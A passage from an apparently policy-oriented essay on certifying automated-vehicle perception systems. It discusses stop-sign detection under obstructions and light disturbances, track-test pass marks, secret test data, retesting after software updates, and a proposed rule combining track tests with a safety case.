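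They applied it to the average confidence of five off-the-shelf detectors in 972 simulated scenarios, then in 1,056 harsher ones. These combined weather and light with obstructions such as parked ambulances, trees and altered signs. When an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the average was almost zero at the stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13.5 metres from the sign. With an altered sign in good light, the average was about 0.40 at the stopping distance, after falling as low as 0.15 a few metres earlier.

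They also filmed two approaches with a real car and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the detector's confidence rose above 0.75, dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, and then recovered. A test that checked only whether the detector had ever recognised the sign would have missed the drop, although a good tracker might have kept tracking the sign through it.

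The distortions in these scenarios are visible, but a laboratory could use the same measure for infrared light or flicker. It would need to score the car's own perception system, since an average over five unrelated detectors doesn't describe any vehicle's performance. Vassilev and colleagues say their threshold isn't a universal safety benchmark. A confidence of 0.75 can mean different things in different systems, and a manufacturer could rescale its scores upward without improving detection. Some end-to-end systems produce no score for stop signs.

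The PRISSMA requirements call for tests of both components and whole vehicles. Régnier and colleagues want component suppliers to show that a slight change in the input doesn't strongly change the output, and to describe the effect of adversarial attacks. Evaluators would then test the vehicle's AI functions in a simulator, on a track and, if possible, on open roads, and report how closely simulated and real behaviour agree. The requirements set no limit for a "slight" or "strong" change. An authority could base approval on the whole car's behaviour and use component results to decide which track tests to run.

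### When a safe stop counts as a pass

Suppose an infrared lamp washes out a stop sign and the car, unable to identify the sign, stops ten metres before the line and waits. It hasn't endangered the cross traffic, so a safety rule should count this as a pass. But if the same car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway because a lamp washed out a speed limit sign, it could cause a serious crash.

The score should therefore depend on whether the response suits the place. At a junction, the car could pass the test by stopping or by slowing enough to stop if anyone appeared. On a motorway, it could keep a moderate speed in its lane or pull over where there was room. In both cases, the laboratory should record how long the car blocked the road.

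A car that stopped at every junction would pass any test made up only of stop signs. To prevent this, the laboratory should mix in runs without a disturbance and runs past junctions that have no stop sign, without giving the car or its maker any information about which is which. The rule would then need a second pass mark, for example no more than 3 needless stops in 300 ordinary runs. This would also give makers a reason to improve the car's perception, because an overly cautious car would fail.

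### Secret tests and new software

Régnier and colleagues require evaluators to keep their test data secret from the maker, so that the maker can't train its system specifically to pass. This works for a collection of pictures, but it becomes less effective over time, because a maker learns a little more about the test each time it submits a new version and sees the score. An authority should limit the number of attempts and replace part of the collection every year.

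Physical tests need less secrecy. The authority can publish the range of lamp strengths and flash rates, then pick the exact values at random on the day of the test. The maker can prepare only by making the car handle the full range, which is what the authority wants. This could also suit the American system, in which makers certify their own cars.

Software updates raise the question of how much testing to repeat. Baldini (2020), in *Testing and certification of automated vehicles (AV) including cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended research and standards to make update tests faster and broader. These aims conflict, since a broad test delays an update that may repair a dangerous fault. The report also called for common measures of how thoroughly a test covers an AI system.

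An authority could reduce the conflict by matching the test to what the update changes. If an update alters only the music player, the maker would show that it leaves the driving software untouched. If it alters the perception network, the camera settings or the image processor, the maker would run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and examine every case where their outputs differ. If the new version corrects 400 errors and introduces 30, it makes fewer errors overall, but engineers should still check whether any of the 30 involve stop signs or pedestrians.

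Prediction preservation is useful at this stage because a maker could check it on millions of recorded frames without paying people to label them. The maker could then repeat a small part of the track test. Sixty runs without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. That is much weaker than the original claim, but sixty runs would be enough to expose a serious mistake within a day. The maker could save a full retest for a new camera or a redesigned network. It could release an urgent safety repair before the track runs, as long as it completed them within a fixed number of days.

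### A rule that all three sides could accept

The track test and the independent team complement each other, because one gives comparable results for known disturbances and the other looks for unknown ones. A combined rule could read:

A requirement could have four parts. First, the vehicle would have to meet the pass mark on a test track for every disturbance in a published catalogue, including those people cannot see. Second, the maker's safety case would also have to cover altered signs, adversarial patterns and other foreseeable distortions, and include the full report of an independent team chosen by the authority. Third, the maker would have to repeat the relevant tests when it changes the vehicle's perception system. Fourth, the authority would have to review the catalogue every two years, using failures found on the road and by independent teams.

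The first catalogue might contain infrared light, lamp flicker, low sun, fog and dirty signs. With 300 three-minute runs for each condition, the track tests would take 75 hours, or about two working weeks. A test that allowed three failures in 773 runs for each condition would take nearly five weeks, unless the laboratory used several cars at once.

Supporters of a fixed requirement would get a list of specific disturbances, a set test and a pass mark that buyers could understand. They would have to accept that there is no separate pass mark for adversarial patterns. That omission is reasonable as long as nobody can define a search for such patterns that is both thorough and repeatable.

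People who oppose singling out unnoticed distortion could accept the rule because it counts a crash in fog the same as a crash under an infrared lamp. They may still object that the catalogue should include a more common danger instead of the lamp. At the review held every two years, the authority could drop the lamp from the catalogue if fleets found no sign of the problem in their recordings.

The safety case would remain the main document, as supporters of a general duty want, and makers could choose filters, sensors, maps or better training. The track tests would set a minimum standard, and a written argument could not replace them. The authority could add a new disturbance to the catalogue without rewriting the rest of the rule.

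The combination of track tests and a safety case would fit most easily into Europe's type approval. In the United States, NHTSA could turn the track tests into a safety standard and cover the safety case in a separate rule, which is where the car industry's trade association suggested putting the procedural parts of the UN text.
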